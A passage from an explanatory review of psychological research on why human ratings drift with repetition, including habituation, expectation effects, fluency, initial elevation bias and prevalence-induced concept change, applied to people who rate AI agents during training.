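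Surprise can affect the score through contrast, where the rater adds something for a pleasant surprise, or through assimilation, where the score moves towards what the rater expected. The table shows both, assuming that the score shifts by a third of the surprise.

| Attempt | Expectation | Surprise | Score with contrast | Score with assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 7.00 |
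| 2 | 5.90 | 2.10 | 8.70 | 7.30 |
| 3 | 6.53 | 1.47 | 8.49 | 7.51 |
| 4 | 6.97 | 1.03 | 8.34 | 7.66 |

The same learning therefore lowers scores in one case and raises them in the other, and both end at 8. Experiments often find assimilation, although discussions of rising expectations usually assume contrast. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) played people short excerpts of songs that they had rated about three months earlier. Before each excerpt, a message predicted that they would like or dislike it. On a nine-point scale, a prediction of dislike lowered the ratings of liked songs by 0.78, and a prediction of liking raised the ratings of disliked songs by 0.55. Ward and Lockhead, in *Sequential Effects and Memory in Category Judgments*, found that judgements of loudness similarly shifted towards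 the sound just before.

With contrast, an agent's scores can fall just after it reaches its best performance, and a developer could easily conclude that the last updates had damaged it. If performance rises by 0.3 on every attempt and the rater's learning rate is 0.3, the surprise settles at 0.3/0.3, or one point, because the rater's expectation rises at the same rate but stays a point behind. When the agent stops improving, the surprise fades to 0.7, then 0.49, and then towards zero, and the scores fall with it.

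Expectation differs from an adaptation level because information can change it without any new exposure. Frederick and Loewenstein describe evidence that prisoners find the last days of a sentence among the hardest, presumably because they have begun to compare prison with freedom. Raters who hear that a much better version is coming next week might likewise mark down the current one. *Money, Happiness, and Aspirations* (McBride, 2009) reports an experiment with payments in which both expectations and comparisons with other people affected reported satisfaction.

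*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) presents simulations suggesting that getting used to rewards, and comparing them with something better, can help a learner behave adaptively. A learner who stayed delighted with the first acceptable result would have little reason to look for a better one.

### Ease credited to the item

A rater's hundredth judgement usually takes less effort than the first, because the rater by then knows the instructions and what to look for. *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) reviews evidence that mental ease, which psychologists call fluency, feels mildly pleasant and generally makes people evaluate things more favourably. A rater who mistakes the ease of judging for a merit of the item will give it a higher score.

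In this explanation, raters become more skilled with practice and find rating easier, so scores should rise even for items they have never seen. Mere exposure can also work through ease, but in that case the repeated item itself becomes easier to take in. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (O'Connor and Cheema, 2018) found that the increase in ease statistically accounted for some of the rise in scores over a sequence. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since people who enjoy a task more may find it easier and also score more generously.

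Raters may not notice the change. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*, participants said that rating had become easier but did not believe their scores had risen. Random ordering doesn't remove the trend, but it spreads the extra points fairly among the items. Developers who train an agent in rounds can't randomise the order across rounds, because the later behaviour doesn't exist until raters have practised on the earlier behaviour.

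The effect of ease on a judgement depends on what people expect and how they interpret the ease. Winkielman and colleagues explain that ease has more influence when it exceeds expectation, so its effect on ratings may level off once a rater is used to quick decisions. In one of their experiments, participants recalled either four childhood events, which was easy, or twelve, which was hard. Participants who had learned that difficulty was a sign that nothing bad had happened judged their childhoods more favourably after the harder task. Those who had learned that it was a sign that something bad had happened judged theirs less favourably after the harder task. A rater who thinks a good proof should be hard to follow may likewise mark down an easy one.

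### Fatigue and short cuts

Practice makes judgement easier, but a long session can make each judgement feel more effortful. Winkielman and colleagues note that people generally avoid mental effort unless it is necessary. A tired rater can save effort by repeating the last label, choosing the middle of the scale, or always preferring the answer on the left.

The effect of repeating the last label is easy to calculate. Let a rater repeat the previous score with probability p and otherwise judge the item correctly. If items arrive in random order,

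average score for an item = (1 − p) × its quality + p × average quality

Suppose half the items deserve 8 and half deserve 4, and p is 0.4. Good items then average 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6, or 7.2, and bad ones average 4.8. The overall average stays at 6, but the difference between good and bad falls from 4 points to 2.4. If an agent keeps improving, the order isn't random, and copied labels make the scores lag behind its improvement.

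A run of identical scores is, by itself, weak evidence of fatigue. In Birnbaum and Rouvere's salary experiment, 57 people gave the same answer for all 22 salaries. Of these, 34 always chose the lowest rating and 14 the highest. Some who chose the lowest said nobody could live on so little, while some who chose the highest found every salary unbelievably generous. Others said they would be unhappy anywhere that paid equally deserving people unequally. A developer who filtered out such raters as careless would have removed people with strong and considered opinions.

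### Telling the accounts apart

The theories make different predictions about an item that the rater has never seen. Suppose one group of raters scores a long run of excellent clips and another scores a long run of poor ones. Both groups then score the same clip of average quality, which looks unlike anything in either run. The table compares their predicted scores with those of raters who have seen neither run.

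| Account | After excellent clips | After poor clips | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Little change | Little change | Responses weaken for repeated and similar clips, and recover after a break |
| Adaptation level | Lower | Higher | Rank has no effect if the average stays the same |
| Range-frequency | Lower | Higher | Rank matters even if the average stays the same |
| Expectation with contrast | Lower | Higher | News about the next clip changes its score |
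| Expectation with assimilation | Higher | Lower | News about the next clip moves its score towards the prediction |
| Ease credited to the item | Higher | Higher | An unfamiliar rating form removes the gain |
| Repeating the last label | Higher | Lower | Many exact repeats, fewer after a break |

A standard of judgement may last overnight. When Ward and Lockhead moved their whole set of sounds a few decibels up or down from the previous day's level, people's errors shifted in the same direction, as if they were still using the old standard. If a familiar clip's score is still low the next morning, a lasting standard is therefore a plausible explanation. Habituation is another, since some of it can last for days, so the researcher should also test an unfamiliar clip.

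More than one process can act on the same rater. Suppose fresh raters give the average clip 5, raters who have seen excellent clips give it 4.5, and raters who have seen poor clips give it 6.5. The two experienced groups average 5.5, and ease would explain this half-point rise over the fresh raters. Contrast would explain why each group is one point from that average, lower after excellent clips and higher after poor ones. This separation assumes that excellent and poor clips shift the standard by equal amounts. A researcher who tested only the group that saw excellent clips would find a half-point fall and underestimate the change in standards by half.

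## Laboratory experiments that repeat the same stimulus

Repeating a physically identical stimulus is the cleanest way to test whether repetition changes ratings, because a steady trend in the scores must then come from the rater. Researchers have done this with photographs, heat, electric shocks, smells and restricted breathing. Most of these experiments asked people how something felt, not how good it was, so the results are better evidence that drift happens than of how large it will be when people rate a robot or a chatbot.

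### Emotional images

Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025), in *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive*, first asked 104 people, mostly students, to rate 26 photographs. For each person, a computer picked the two images with the most positive ratings and the two with the most negative. The person then saw each of the four images ten times in a row, for five seconds each time, and after every showing rated how it made them feel at that moment on a slider from −30 to +30. The researchers reversed the sign for negative images, so that a higher number meant a stronger reaction.

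Reactions to both kinds of image weakened, but faster for the positive ones. A second experiment, run online with 239 people who all saw the same eight images, gave the same pattern. The last column of the table gives the total change implied by the average slope over the nine repetitions after the first showing.

| | Average first rating | Change per repetition | Change over nine repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
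| Experiment 1, positive images | 20.0 | −0.63 | −5.7 (28%) |
| Experiment 1, negative images | 24.8 | −0.45 | −4.1 (16%) |
| Experiment 2, positive images | 10.2 | −0.37 | −3.3 (33%) |
| Experiment 2, negative images | 18.4 | −0.25 | −2.3 (12%) |

People's most extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time because they were partly due to chance. This does not explain the slopes in the first experiment, which start from the first of the ten later showings, not from the ratings the computer used to pick the images.

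The decline is well established in these data, but the evidence that its speed differs between positive and negative images is weaker. The difference was only just statistically significant in both experiments (p = 0.03 and p = 0.047), though Yartsev and colleagues had registered the prediction before the second. They also found that most earlier studies had detected no difference, but those studies were small, with as few as eight participants.

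On the original slider, ratings of positive images fell and ratings of negative images rose, moving towards neutral as habituation predicts. In the first experiment, the gap between the average ratings of positive and negative images shrank by 9.7 points, or 22%. The average rating over all the images moved by only 0.8 points.

Boredom is a possible alternative explanation. Participants in the second experiment rated their interest at 4.1 out of 7 at the start and 2.5 on average during the task. Positive reactions still faded faster after Yartsev and colleagues adjusted for interest. But the adjustment used each person's average interest, which cannot account for a fall between that person's first and tenth ratings. Some of the overall decline may therefore come from people who had stopped paying attention and left the slider nearer the middle.

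### Heat and electric shocks

Experimenters can control pain more precisely than most feelings, because a machine can deliver the same temperature or current every time. Iwakuma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-nociceptive properties of cardiopulmonary baroreceptors in patients with chronic back pain*, applied ten identical heat pulses, a few seconds apart, to the forearms of 11 young, healthy people. They told the participants that the pulses would vary at random, so nobody had a reason to expect a steady fall or to repeat a number to be consistent. Pain ratings still fell across the ten pulses, by an average of 42% in this group and 32% in 12 patients with chronic back pain. People differed widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in each group.

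The pulses in each series all landed on the same patch of skin, so sensory adaptation could explain part of the fall in ratings. *Habituation to pain*, a review of 63 studies of healthy people, describes an experiment in which ratings dropped quickly at first when the heat stayed in one place, but declined slowly and steadily when it moved around. The fast drop probably reflects changes in the nerve endings, while the slow decline suggests a change further along the pathway to the brain.

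Other pain experiments found that ratings rose, and the review concludes that the direction can depend on the timescale. In a study of 100 people, the experimenters gave a series of heat pulses to one patch of skin, did the same to neighbouring patches, and later returned to each. Ratings rose within a series but fell from one series to the next. In a study of ten people, pain increased over a rapid burst of laser pulses, decreased from one burst to the next, and stayed level over longer runs of bursts. In a third study, 28 people received painful heat on eight days. Their ratings rose during each day but fell from day to day, and the rise within a day became smaller over the experiment.

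Researchers could easily draw opposite conclusions from such data. Suppose a person's ratings climb steadily from 50 to 60 on the first day and from 40 to 45 on the eighth. A researcher who studies only the first day finds a rise of 10 points, while one who compares the daily averages finds a fall from 55 to 42.5. Both are right, so a single correction for "the effect of repetition" would be wrong for one of these comparisons. The pattern fits the dual-process theory, in which sensitisation is strongest early in a session and habituation can last for days.

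Timescale doesn't explain every disagreement. Within single sessions, ratings fell over five heat pulses in a study of 191 people but rose over 12 electric shocks in a study of 142. Both samples were far larger than the field's median of 16. The intervals between stimuli also differed, and the review does not identify which difference mattered.

Participants' expectations can also affect the trend in their ratings, even when the stimulus is constant. In one long experiment, researchers told some people that the pain would lessen over the days and others that it would grow. Ratings fell in the first group and stayed level in the second. The groups had only about ten people each, but other studies in the review that led people to expect worse pain found similar effects.

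Attention may also affect how much ratings drift. In an experiment with ankle shocks, pain ratings fell when participants were distracted but not when they attended to the shocks. In a later study, distraction made no difference. If the first result holds more widely, ratings from people who concentrate on each item should drift less than ratings from those who are distracted.

### People who drift in opposite directions

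Averaging ratings across people can hide individual changes in opposite directions. In *Brain mechanisms of short-term habituation and sensitization toward dyspnea* (breathlessness), Stoeckel, Esser and colleagues (2015) made breathing difficult for 46 healthy people by adding resistance to the air supply of a face mask. Each person went through ten 24-second blocks of strong resistance, separated by blocks of mild resistance. After each block, they rated the intensity and unpleasantness of their breathlessness from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each person's average for the last five strong blocks with their average for the first five.

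| | Ratings rose | No change | Ratings fell | Range of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 25 people (54.5%) | 7 (15%) | 14 (30.5%) | −1.3 to +3 |
| Unpleasantness | 29 people (63%) | 3 (6.5%) | 14 (30.5%) | −1.7 to +3 |

The percentages overstate how much is known about individuals. Any difference between the two averages, however small, counted as a rise or a fall, so random inconsistency alone would put some people in each group. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the 25 to 14 for intensity would occur about 11% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the 29 to 14 for unpleasantness about 3% of the time. The evidence that unpleasantness tended to rise is therefore stronger than the evidence for intensity.

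The stimulus was also less constant than a photograph, because people can change how they breathe against a resistance. Stoeckel and colleagues found that in the later blocks participants inhaled with slightly less force and had slightly more carbon dioxide in their breath. These physical changes may explain a small part of the change in ratings.

A questionnaire gives better evidence of lasting differences between people. More anxious participants were more likely to give rising ratings, with a correlation of 0.46 for unpleasantness and between 0.32 and 0.36 for intensity. Pure noise in the ratings would not produce this link. But anxiety accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in unpleasantness, so an anxiety score would be a poor basis for correcting an individual rater.

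The image study also found that reactions to positive images faded faster in more anxious people. In its first experiment, these reactions fell by 0.80 points per repetition among people with many anxiety symptoms and by 0.47 among those with few. Anxiety made no clear difference to reactions to negative images. In the second experiment, Yartsev and colleagues tried to test whether anxiety causes the faster decline by telling half the participants that they would have to give a speech. The other half expected only to write an essay, but their anxiety rose by a similar amount, so the comparison failed. The researchers instead compared participants by how anxious they reported feeling after these instructions, and reactions to positive images again fell faster among the more anxious. This doesn't show that anxiety is the cause, because anxious people may differ in other ways that affect how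 fast they habituate.

Pain researchers have reported similar splits. In the study of 142 people who received electric shocks, a quarter gave falling ratings although the average rose. In an experiment with 27 people over 11 days of painful heat, the average did not change, but 14 people's ratings went up and 13 people's went down. Chance would also produce a split this even, so it matters whether the same people drift the same way when they return. *Habituation to pain* reports that one recent study compared people's pain ratings on two visits and found very low reliability. A developer who measured a rater's drift in one session might therefore have little idea how to correct that rater's scores in a later one.

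### Smells and a clean-air control

A control stimulus can help distinguish a change in sensation from a change in how people use the scale. In *A Behavioral and Electrophysiological Investigation of Effects of Visual Congruence*, Fallon, Giesbrecht and colleagues (2020) gave 25 people a continuous floral scent for 145 seconds in each of ten blocks, and clean air at the same flow rate in five other blocks. Participants rated the strength of the smell at the start of each block and every 30 seconds after that, on a line from "No odor" to "Extremely Intense".

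Ratings were highest early in the blocks, and the gap between scent and clean air shrank steadily, although people still rated the scent as stronger at every point. A stricter rater (a lower a in the earlier equation) would mark down scent and clean air equally, so stricter rating alone cannot explain the shrinking gap. The gap could have narrowed because the sensation weakened or because people used less of the scale (a fall in c). The clean-air control cannot rule out the second explanation.

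Fallon and colleagues had also asked another 25 people to report only whether they could smell anything, by pressing a button after each of a series of pictures while a scent flowed for two minutes. They reported the scent less often as time went on, which makes it less likely that the explanation is a change in how people use a rating scale. But the scent was always present during these blocks, so the result could also mean that people became more reluctant to answer yes. Participants reported the scent more often after a picture of flowers than after one of an everyday object, but this difference had disappeared by the last 24 seconds.

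### Liking over many exposures

In the experiments described so far, people mostly rated the strength of a reaction. Mere exposure experiments instead measure how much people like something after seeing it a varying number of times. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 268 curves from 81 articles. The typical curve was an inverted U, in which liking rises with exposure, levels off and then falls.

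They describe the curve by a positive slope and a negative quadratic effect. For n exposures, such a curve has the form

liking = a + bn − cn²

where b and c are positive. Liking peaks when n equals b/(2c). If b is 0.1 and c is 0.001, the peak comes at 50 exposures, while a c of 0.005 would bring it forward to 10.

The number of exposures at which liking peaks seems to vary with the material. *Headlines win elections*, a study of exposure to political news, reports that earlier work found reliable gains at about ten presentations, with reversals for some kinds of stimulus, especially at 30 or more. Music may take longer to wear out. In *Listen, Learn, Like! Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Involved in the Mere Exposure Effect*, 21 people rated melodies they had heard 0, 2, 8 or 32 times. They preferred the melodies they had heard 32 times to the new ones, and no other difference was statistically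 significant. Montoya and colleagues likewise found the inverted U for things people saw but not for things they heard. Some experiments find no effect, such as one in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, where repeated half-second views of portraits did not change how much 24 people liked them.

Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U when people gave their ratings after seeing all the stimuli. Paid raters normally score each item as it arrives, so the published curve may be a poor guide to how scores change during a rating session.

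The effect of repetition also depends on how pleasant the stimulus is at first. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell and rate the same odours in several sessions. All the odours became more familiar, but only the neutral and mildly pleasant ones were rated as more pleasant over time. Pleasantness ratings for the unpleasant and very pleasant odours stayed the same, so repetition narrowed the gap between the neutral or mildly pleasant odours and the very pleasant ones.

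Liking for one item can also depend on how often people see the others. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, collected earlier experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, these characters averaged 0.77 when the other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. These experiments may have differed in other ways, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran their own, in which they varied an item's absolute number of exposures separately from its number relative to the other items. People gave higher ratings to items they had seen nine times when the other items had appeared less often than that. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect.

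In other experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven found that the items they showed most often also aroused stronger emotions, whereas emotions faded in the image study. Both results could hold because the two studies made different comparisons. Mrkva and Van Boven compared frequent items with rare ones, and they argue that frequent items stand out from the rest. Yartsev and colleagues compared the first and tenth showings of one image in an unbroken run, so it had nothing else to stand out from. If a rater sees an agent repeat one movement many times, the movement could grow duller with each showing and still make a stronger impression than one seen only once.

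### From feelings to judgements of quality

Brain scans may not show whether the feeling or the report has changed. In *Give me a pain that I am used to*, Paul, Tik and colleagues (2021) gave 23 people painful and harmless electric shocks in a scanner over four runs of about six minutes each. Responses to the painful shocks weakened from the first run to the last in several brain regions. One was the anterior midcingulate cortex, which researchers associate with the emotional side of pain. Responses to the harmless shocks did not weaken there. The people in the scanner gave no ratings during the experiment, so the researchers repeated the procedure with ten others, whose pain ratings stayed flat.

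The mismatch could mean that the brain habituates before a person would report any difference. It could also come from the design, since the ratings came from a separate group of only ten people using a four-point scale, which might hide a small decline. Paul and colleagues' results do show that a weaker brain response is not enough to infer a lower score.

Judgements of quality may also behave differently from feelings. A person can grow tired of a well-made film and still call it well made. Of these experiments, those in *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* come closest to measuring such a judgement. People repeatedly rated how acceptable sentences were on a seven-point scale, and across three experiments their ratings rose by about half a point early on, then stayed level, well below the top of the scale. In the first experiment by Yartsev and colleagues, ratings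 of positive images fell by a similar amount, just under 0.6 points on a slider labelled from −3 to +3. Neither result necessarily shows how the scores people give an agent would drift, so experiments that show raters the same robot clips again are more informative.

Ratings in the sentence study may have levelled off because judgements had settled, or because people remembered the score they gave to each type of sentence and used it again. The second possibility is a problem for any experiment that repeats items, because a rater who reuses a remembered score for a repeated clip will look stable even if they would now score a new clip of the same quality differently.

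## Studies of repeated self-reports and long runs of judgements

New items stop raters from reusing remembered scores, but they also make drift harder to identify. If a person reports less anxiety on the second day of a diary than on the first, they may be calmer, or they may be using the scale differently. Researchers can separate these possibilities by randomizing when each person starts rating or the order of the items.

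### Higher reports the first time

For over fifty years, survey researchers have noticed that people tend to report fewer symptoms at a second interview than at the first. Some called this attenuation, which implies that the later reports are too low. The alternative explanation is initial elevation, in which people report stronger feelings or symptoms the first time someone asks.

In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018) tried to tell the two apart in four field studies with staggered start dates. The first followed law graduates preparing for a bar examination, and their partners. One group filled in a diary twice a day for 44 days, starting five weeks before the examination. Other groups first answered the same questions two weeks before it, the day before it, or a week after it. On each of these dates, the researchers could compare newcomers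 with practised diarists at the same distance from the examination.

The table gives the graduates' results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means first reports were higher.

| Comparison | Morning anxiety | Evening anxiety | Physical symptoms | Evening vigour | Hours of study |
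|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diarists' first day and a week later | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Newcomers and diarists, two weeks before | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Newcomers and diarists, the day before | 0.31 | −0.20 | 0.79 | 0.06 | −0.47 |
| Newcomers and diarists, a week after | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.88 | −0.20 | 0.26 |

The first row probably understates the effect on anxiety, because anxiety should have risen as the examination came closer. The last two rows are imprecise, because only 19 graduates started the day before the examination and 23 a week after it. Assignment was not fully random, since everyone who joined in the final year of recruitment went into the diary group.

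The second study avoided that problem by randomly assigning 246 premedical students to seven start dates. First reports were again higher for morning anxiety (0.56) and physical symptoms (0.34), and this time also for hours of study (0.43), but not for evening anxiety. An error of this size can be larger than the real change being measured. The students' symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations from the day before their examination to the day after. Shrout and colleagues calculate that the fall would have looked nearly three times as large if the first of those reports had been a student's first ever.

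In the third study, 870 college students took surveys two months apart, and the effects on their self-reports were smaller, from 0.15 to 0.29. Some students rated a roommate's distress instead of their own, and their first ratings were also higher, by 0.13. Of these results, the roommate ratings are most like scoring an agent, because the rater judges someone else.

If newcomers average 2.5 for anxiety and practised diarists average 2.0, the gap doesn't show which average is accurate. Shrout and colleagues favour initial elevation mainly because of the newcomers who started a week after the bar examination. Most were on holiday by then and had little reason to be anxious, yet they reported much more anxiety than the diarists. In the studies of students, each group's reports also matched the common trend soon after the first day, which is evidence against a slow decline. But a single lasting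 drop after the first report would fit the same data, and the researchers had no outside measure of anxiety to rule it out.

The fourth study tested whether people exaggerate at the start because they are telling a researcher their news. Shrout and colleagues told some students that a diary study about an examination was full, and offered them a week in a supposedly unrelated health study with the same questions about mood and symptoms. When those who accepted later began the examination diary, their reports were no higher than those of students who had kept it all along. Students who declined, and so began the diary without practice, reported more anxiety (0.56) and more symptoms (0.92). Practice with the questions seems to matter more than the start of a new study, although the students chose whether to get that practice.

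### Why some studies find no elevation

Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, repeated the comparison online with 5,285 people in three experiments. In the first, one group answered on a Tuesday and again on Wednesday, while another answered only on Wednesday. On a scale from 1 to 5, Wednesday's anxiety ratings averaged 2.36 among newcomers and 2.02 among people who had also answered on Tuesday, an effect of 0.33. The effect was 0.26 for negative feelings in general, 0.13 for positive feelings and 0.04 for vigour. In the third experiment, with surveys two weeks apart, newcomers reported slightly more symptoms of anxiety, depression and physical illness, with effects of 0.12 to 0.13.

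The second experiment tested whether taking a survey calms people down. On the first day, one group rated their serenity and other feelings, but not their anxiety. On the second day, both groups rated their serenity and anxiety. If the first survey had calmed people, the practised group should have reported less anxiety, but the two groups hardly differed (−0.06). The elevation therefore seems to require practice with the particular questions, which suggests that a change in how people report a feeling (terms a and c in the earlier equation) is more likely than a change in the feeling itself.

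In contrast, *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (Cerino, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) found little or no elevation across seven studies in which people of varied ages reported their feelings during daily life. The combined effects ranged from −0.05 to 0.14, with no reliable elevation for negative feelings. As Anvari and colleagues point out, these analyses compared people's early reports with their own later ones and had no control group, so changes in people's lives could have hidden an elevation. In the bar examination study, for example, the effect for morning anxiety was 0.47 when the researchers compared diarists with themselves, but 0.82 when they compared newcomers with diarists two weeks before the examination.

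That objection doesn't apply to *No Initial Elevation on Personality Self-Reports in an Online Convenience Sample* (2024), in which Anvari, Arslan and colleagues used a randomised design with 3,329 people. They expected newcomers to report more self-consciousness, an undesirable trait, and less of desirable traits such as assertiveness. But across five personality traits and life satisfaction, the effects ranged only from −0.07 to 0.04. The sample was large enough to rule out effects beyond 0.16 in either direction.

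People may have a more settled answer to whether they take charge than to how uneasy they feel right now. The response scale may also matter, since the mood questions ran from "not at all" to "extremely" and the personality questions ran from disagreement to agreement. Or the participants may have been too experienced to show the effect. They had completed a median of 368 earlier studies on the same platform, compared with 23 in two of the 2023 experiments. Experience would explain the difference only if they had seen personality questions more often than mood questions.

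Household surveys provide some evidence that experience with a survey affects people's ratings. In German and Swiss panels that Anvari and colleagues discuss in the personality study, new members rated their life satisfaction 0.16 to 0.64 points higher on an 11-point scale than people who had answered in earlier years. New members may differ from long-standing ones in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that life satisfaction ratings are unaffected by repeated answering.

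It is safest for a developer to assume that a new rater's first scores may not be comparable with their later ones. There is no standard correction, because the effect ranges from nothing to 1.09 standard deviations. Shrout and colleagues found the largest effect in the morning anxiety of the graduates' partners the day before the bar examination. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* reports that the spread of people's answers also differed between the first day and a week later, so subtracting a constant from the first scores would not be enough.

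### Scores that rise with experience

In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema found that people gave higher scores as they judged a long series of performances or pieces of writing. They analysed 5,511 scores from the three regular judges of the television contest *Dancing with the Stars* over 20 seasons, and found that each judge's average rose from season to season.

The dancers may also have improved, so the researchers looked for signs of it. According to the University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time*, guest judges' scores did not rise over time, and the professional dance partners' growing experience did not explain the rise in the regular judges' scores. The guest judges' scores are the better evidence, because the guests judged the same contest without the regular judges' years of practice. But nobody showed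 the regular judges an old performance again, so the dancers may still have improved somewhat.

University grades followed a similar pattern. O'Connor and Cheema found that the average grade rose as the same instructor taught a course again, even after accounting for general grade inflation. The Association for Psychological Science describes the increase as roughly from a B+ to an A− over about 20 offerings, which is 0.4 grade points on the usual American scale, or about 0.02 per offering. Students would not notice such a change from one term to the next, but it could affect a comparison between a new instructor and an experienced one. O'Connor and Cheema also found that ratings rose among 865 leading Amazon reviewers, although reviewers may get better at choosing what they buy.

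The short-story experiment rules out most of these alternatives. Over two weeks, 168 students read and rated ten stories, one a day, in random order. Because the order was random, later stories were no better on average than earlier ones, but they received higher scores. The students gave 1,572 of 1,680 possible ratings, so missing answers are unlikely to explain much of the trend.

To test whether ease was the cause, O'Connor and Cheema ran another experiment online and used mediation analysis, which splits a trend into steps. The first step links the number of stories a person has rated to how easy rating feels. The second links ease to the score, for people at the same point in the series. As an invented example, if each story added 0.1 to ease, and each point of ease went with a score 0.3 points higher, ease would account for a rise of 0.03 points per story. The results were consistent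 with ease being the cause, but the researchers only measured ease and did not manipulate it. An experiment that made the task harder halfway through would be a stronger test.

### Categories that widen as examples become rare

The mix of good and bad items in the story experiment stayed the same on average, but Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) deliberately changed the mix of items in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots.

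The group that saw a constant mix of colours judged the last 200 dots as they had judged the first 200. As blue dots became rare, the other group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The change was largest for colours in the middle of the range. Judgements of obviously blue and obviously purple dots hardly changed, so a check that used only those dots would have missed the shift.

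The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, when the drop was sudden, and when they asked people to be consistent and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. In the statistical model, the offer of money reduced the shift by about 30%, but people given only the instruction shifted more than people given no instruction. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed, and people called fewer ambiguous dots blue.

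Two further experiments used judgements more like those of a safety rater. In one, 48 students began to see threats in milder faces as threatening faces became rare. In the other, participants acted as an ethics committee and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. When the mix stayed constant, they were as likely to reject an ambiguous proposal at the end as at the beginning. This is some evidence against a general rise in leniency with practice, although a yes-or-no decision may be too coarse to detect a small one.

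A widening category can hide much of an agent's improvement. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers are clearly harmful and 30% are borderline. Raters flag all of the clearly harmful answers and a fifth of the borderline ones, or 26% of all answers. After more training, only 5% of answers are clearly harmful and 30% are still borderline, but raters now flag half of the borderline ones, so they flag 20% of all answers. The share of answers flagged has fallen by less than a quarter, even though the share that are clearly harmful has fallen by three quarters.

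Range-frequency theory offers an explanation. It holds that a judgement depends on an item's place in the range and its rank among the items shown. If colours are scored from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), a dot at 40 in an even mix has a range value and a rank value of 0.4. Assuming people call a dot blue when its judged value exceeds 0.5, they don't call this one blue. When only 6% of dots come from the blue half, about 75% of all dots are more purple than this one, so its rank value rises to 0.75. Weighting range and rank equally gives a judged value of 0.58, so people now call the dot blue.

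The explanation suggests a remedy, which Levari tested in a later paper. According to Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Levari extended the range of the rare category while making its members less common, and this reduced or removed the effect. In the example, if a few of the rare dots were so blue that the scale ran to 200, the range value of the dot at 40 would halve to 0.2. Its judged value would be 0.48, and people would again call it not blue.

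*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* finds that a rival to range-frequency theory, in which people keep adjusting the line between categories, also predicts the size and timing of the colour shift. Neither model explains why some people don't show the effect. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite evidence that older adults in particular may not show it. Albrecht and Spektor describe studies that found the effect for judgements of women's body size but not men's, and suggest that people's existing ideas about a category may limit how far that category shifts.

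Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network to sort items into two categories while one became rare. It erred in the opposite direction from people. When few test items came from one category, the network recognised nearly all the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. If larger models behave similarly, human raters could start to see faults that aren't there as real ones become rare, while an automated checker could miss some of those that remain.

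### Faster answers

Raters also speed up. *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* (Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) analysed surveys that 954 Americans aged 50 or over answered on their phones, up to six times a day for a week. The typical time to rate a negative feeling, such as anger or loneliness, fell from 6.4 seconds in the first survey to 4.1 seconds after 10 to 12 surveys.

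People could answer faster because of practice or carelessness. To separate the two, Schneider and colleagues used a model in which a person gathers evidence at some speed until they have enough to answer. Someone who needs six units of evidence and gathers one per second takes six seconds to answer. If they later need only five units and gather 1.25 per second, they take four seconds. The researchers estimated that people both gathered evidence faster, by about 0.75 standard deviations, and needed less of it before answering, by about 0.83.

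The first change fits judging becoming easier, and the second fits raters taking less care. A developer who discards all fast ratings would therefore lose some ratings from people who had become good at the task. Speed also doesn't show that scores have drifted, since Schneider and colleagues note that earlier studies of such surveys found little change in the average levels people reported.

### What random order can and cannot do

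The direction of drift in these studies depends on what people judged and on what else they saw.

| What people judged | What changed | Direction of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Their own negative feelings and symptoms | They had answered before | Usually down after the first report, by varying amounts |
| Their own personality, among experienced respondents | They had answered before | Little or none |
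| Dances, coursework and stories | They had judged more of them | Up, slowly |
| Colours, faces and research proposals | They had judged more of them, with a constant mix | Little or none |
| Colours, faces and research proposals | One category became rare | More borderline items put in the rare category |

An improving agent could cause several of these effects at once. Practice may make raters more generous, but as bad behaviour becomes rarer, they may also become stricter about what remains. The two effects could cancel out in the average score and still change how raters judge borderline cases.

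Random order protects comparisons because it gives every item the same chance of an early or a late position. If drift adds the same amount to any item at a given position, then over many random orders

average score of an item = q + D

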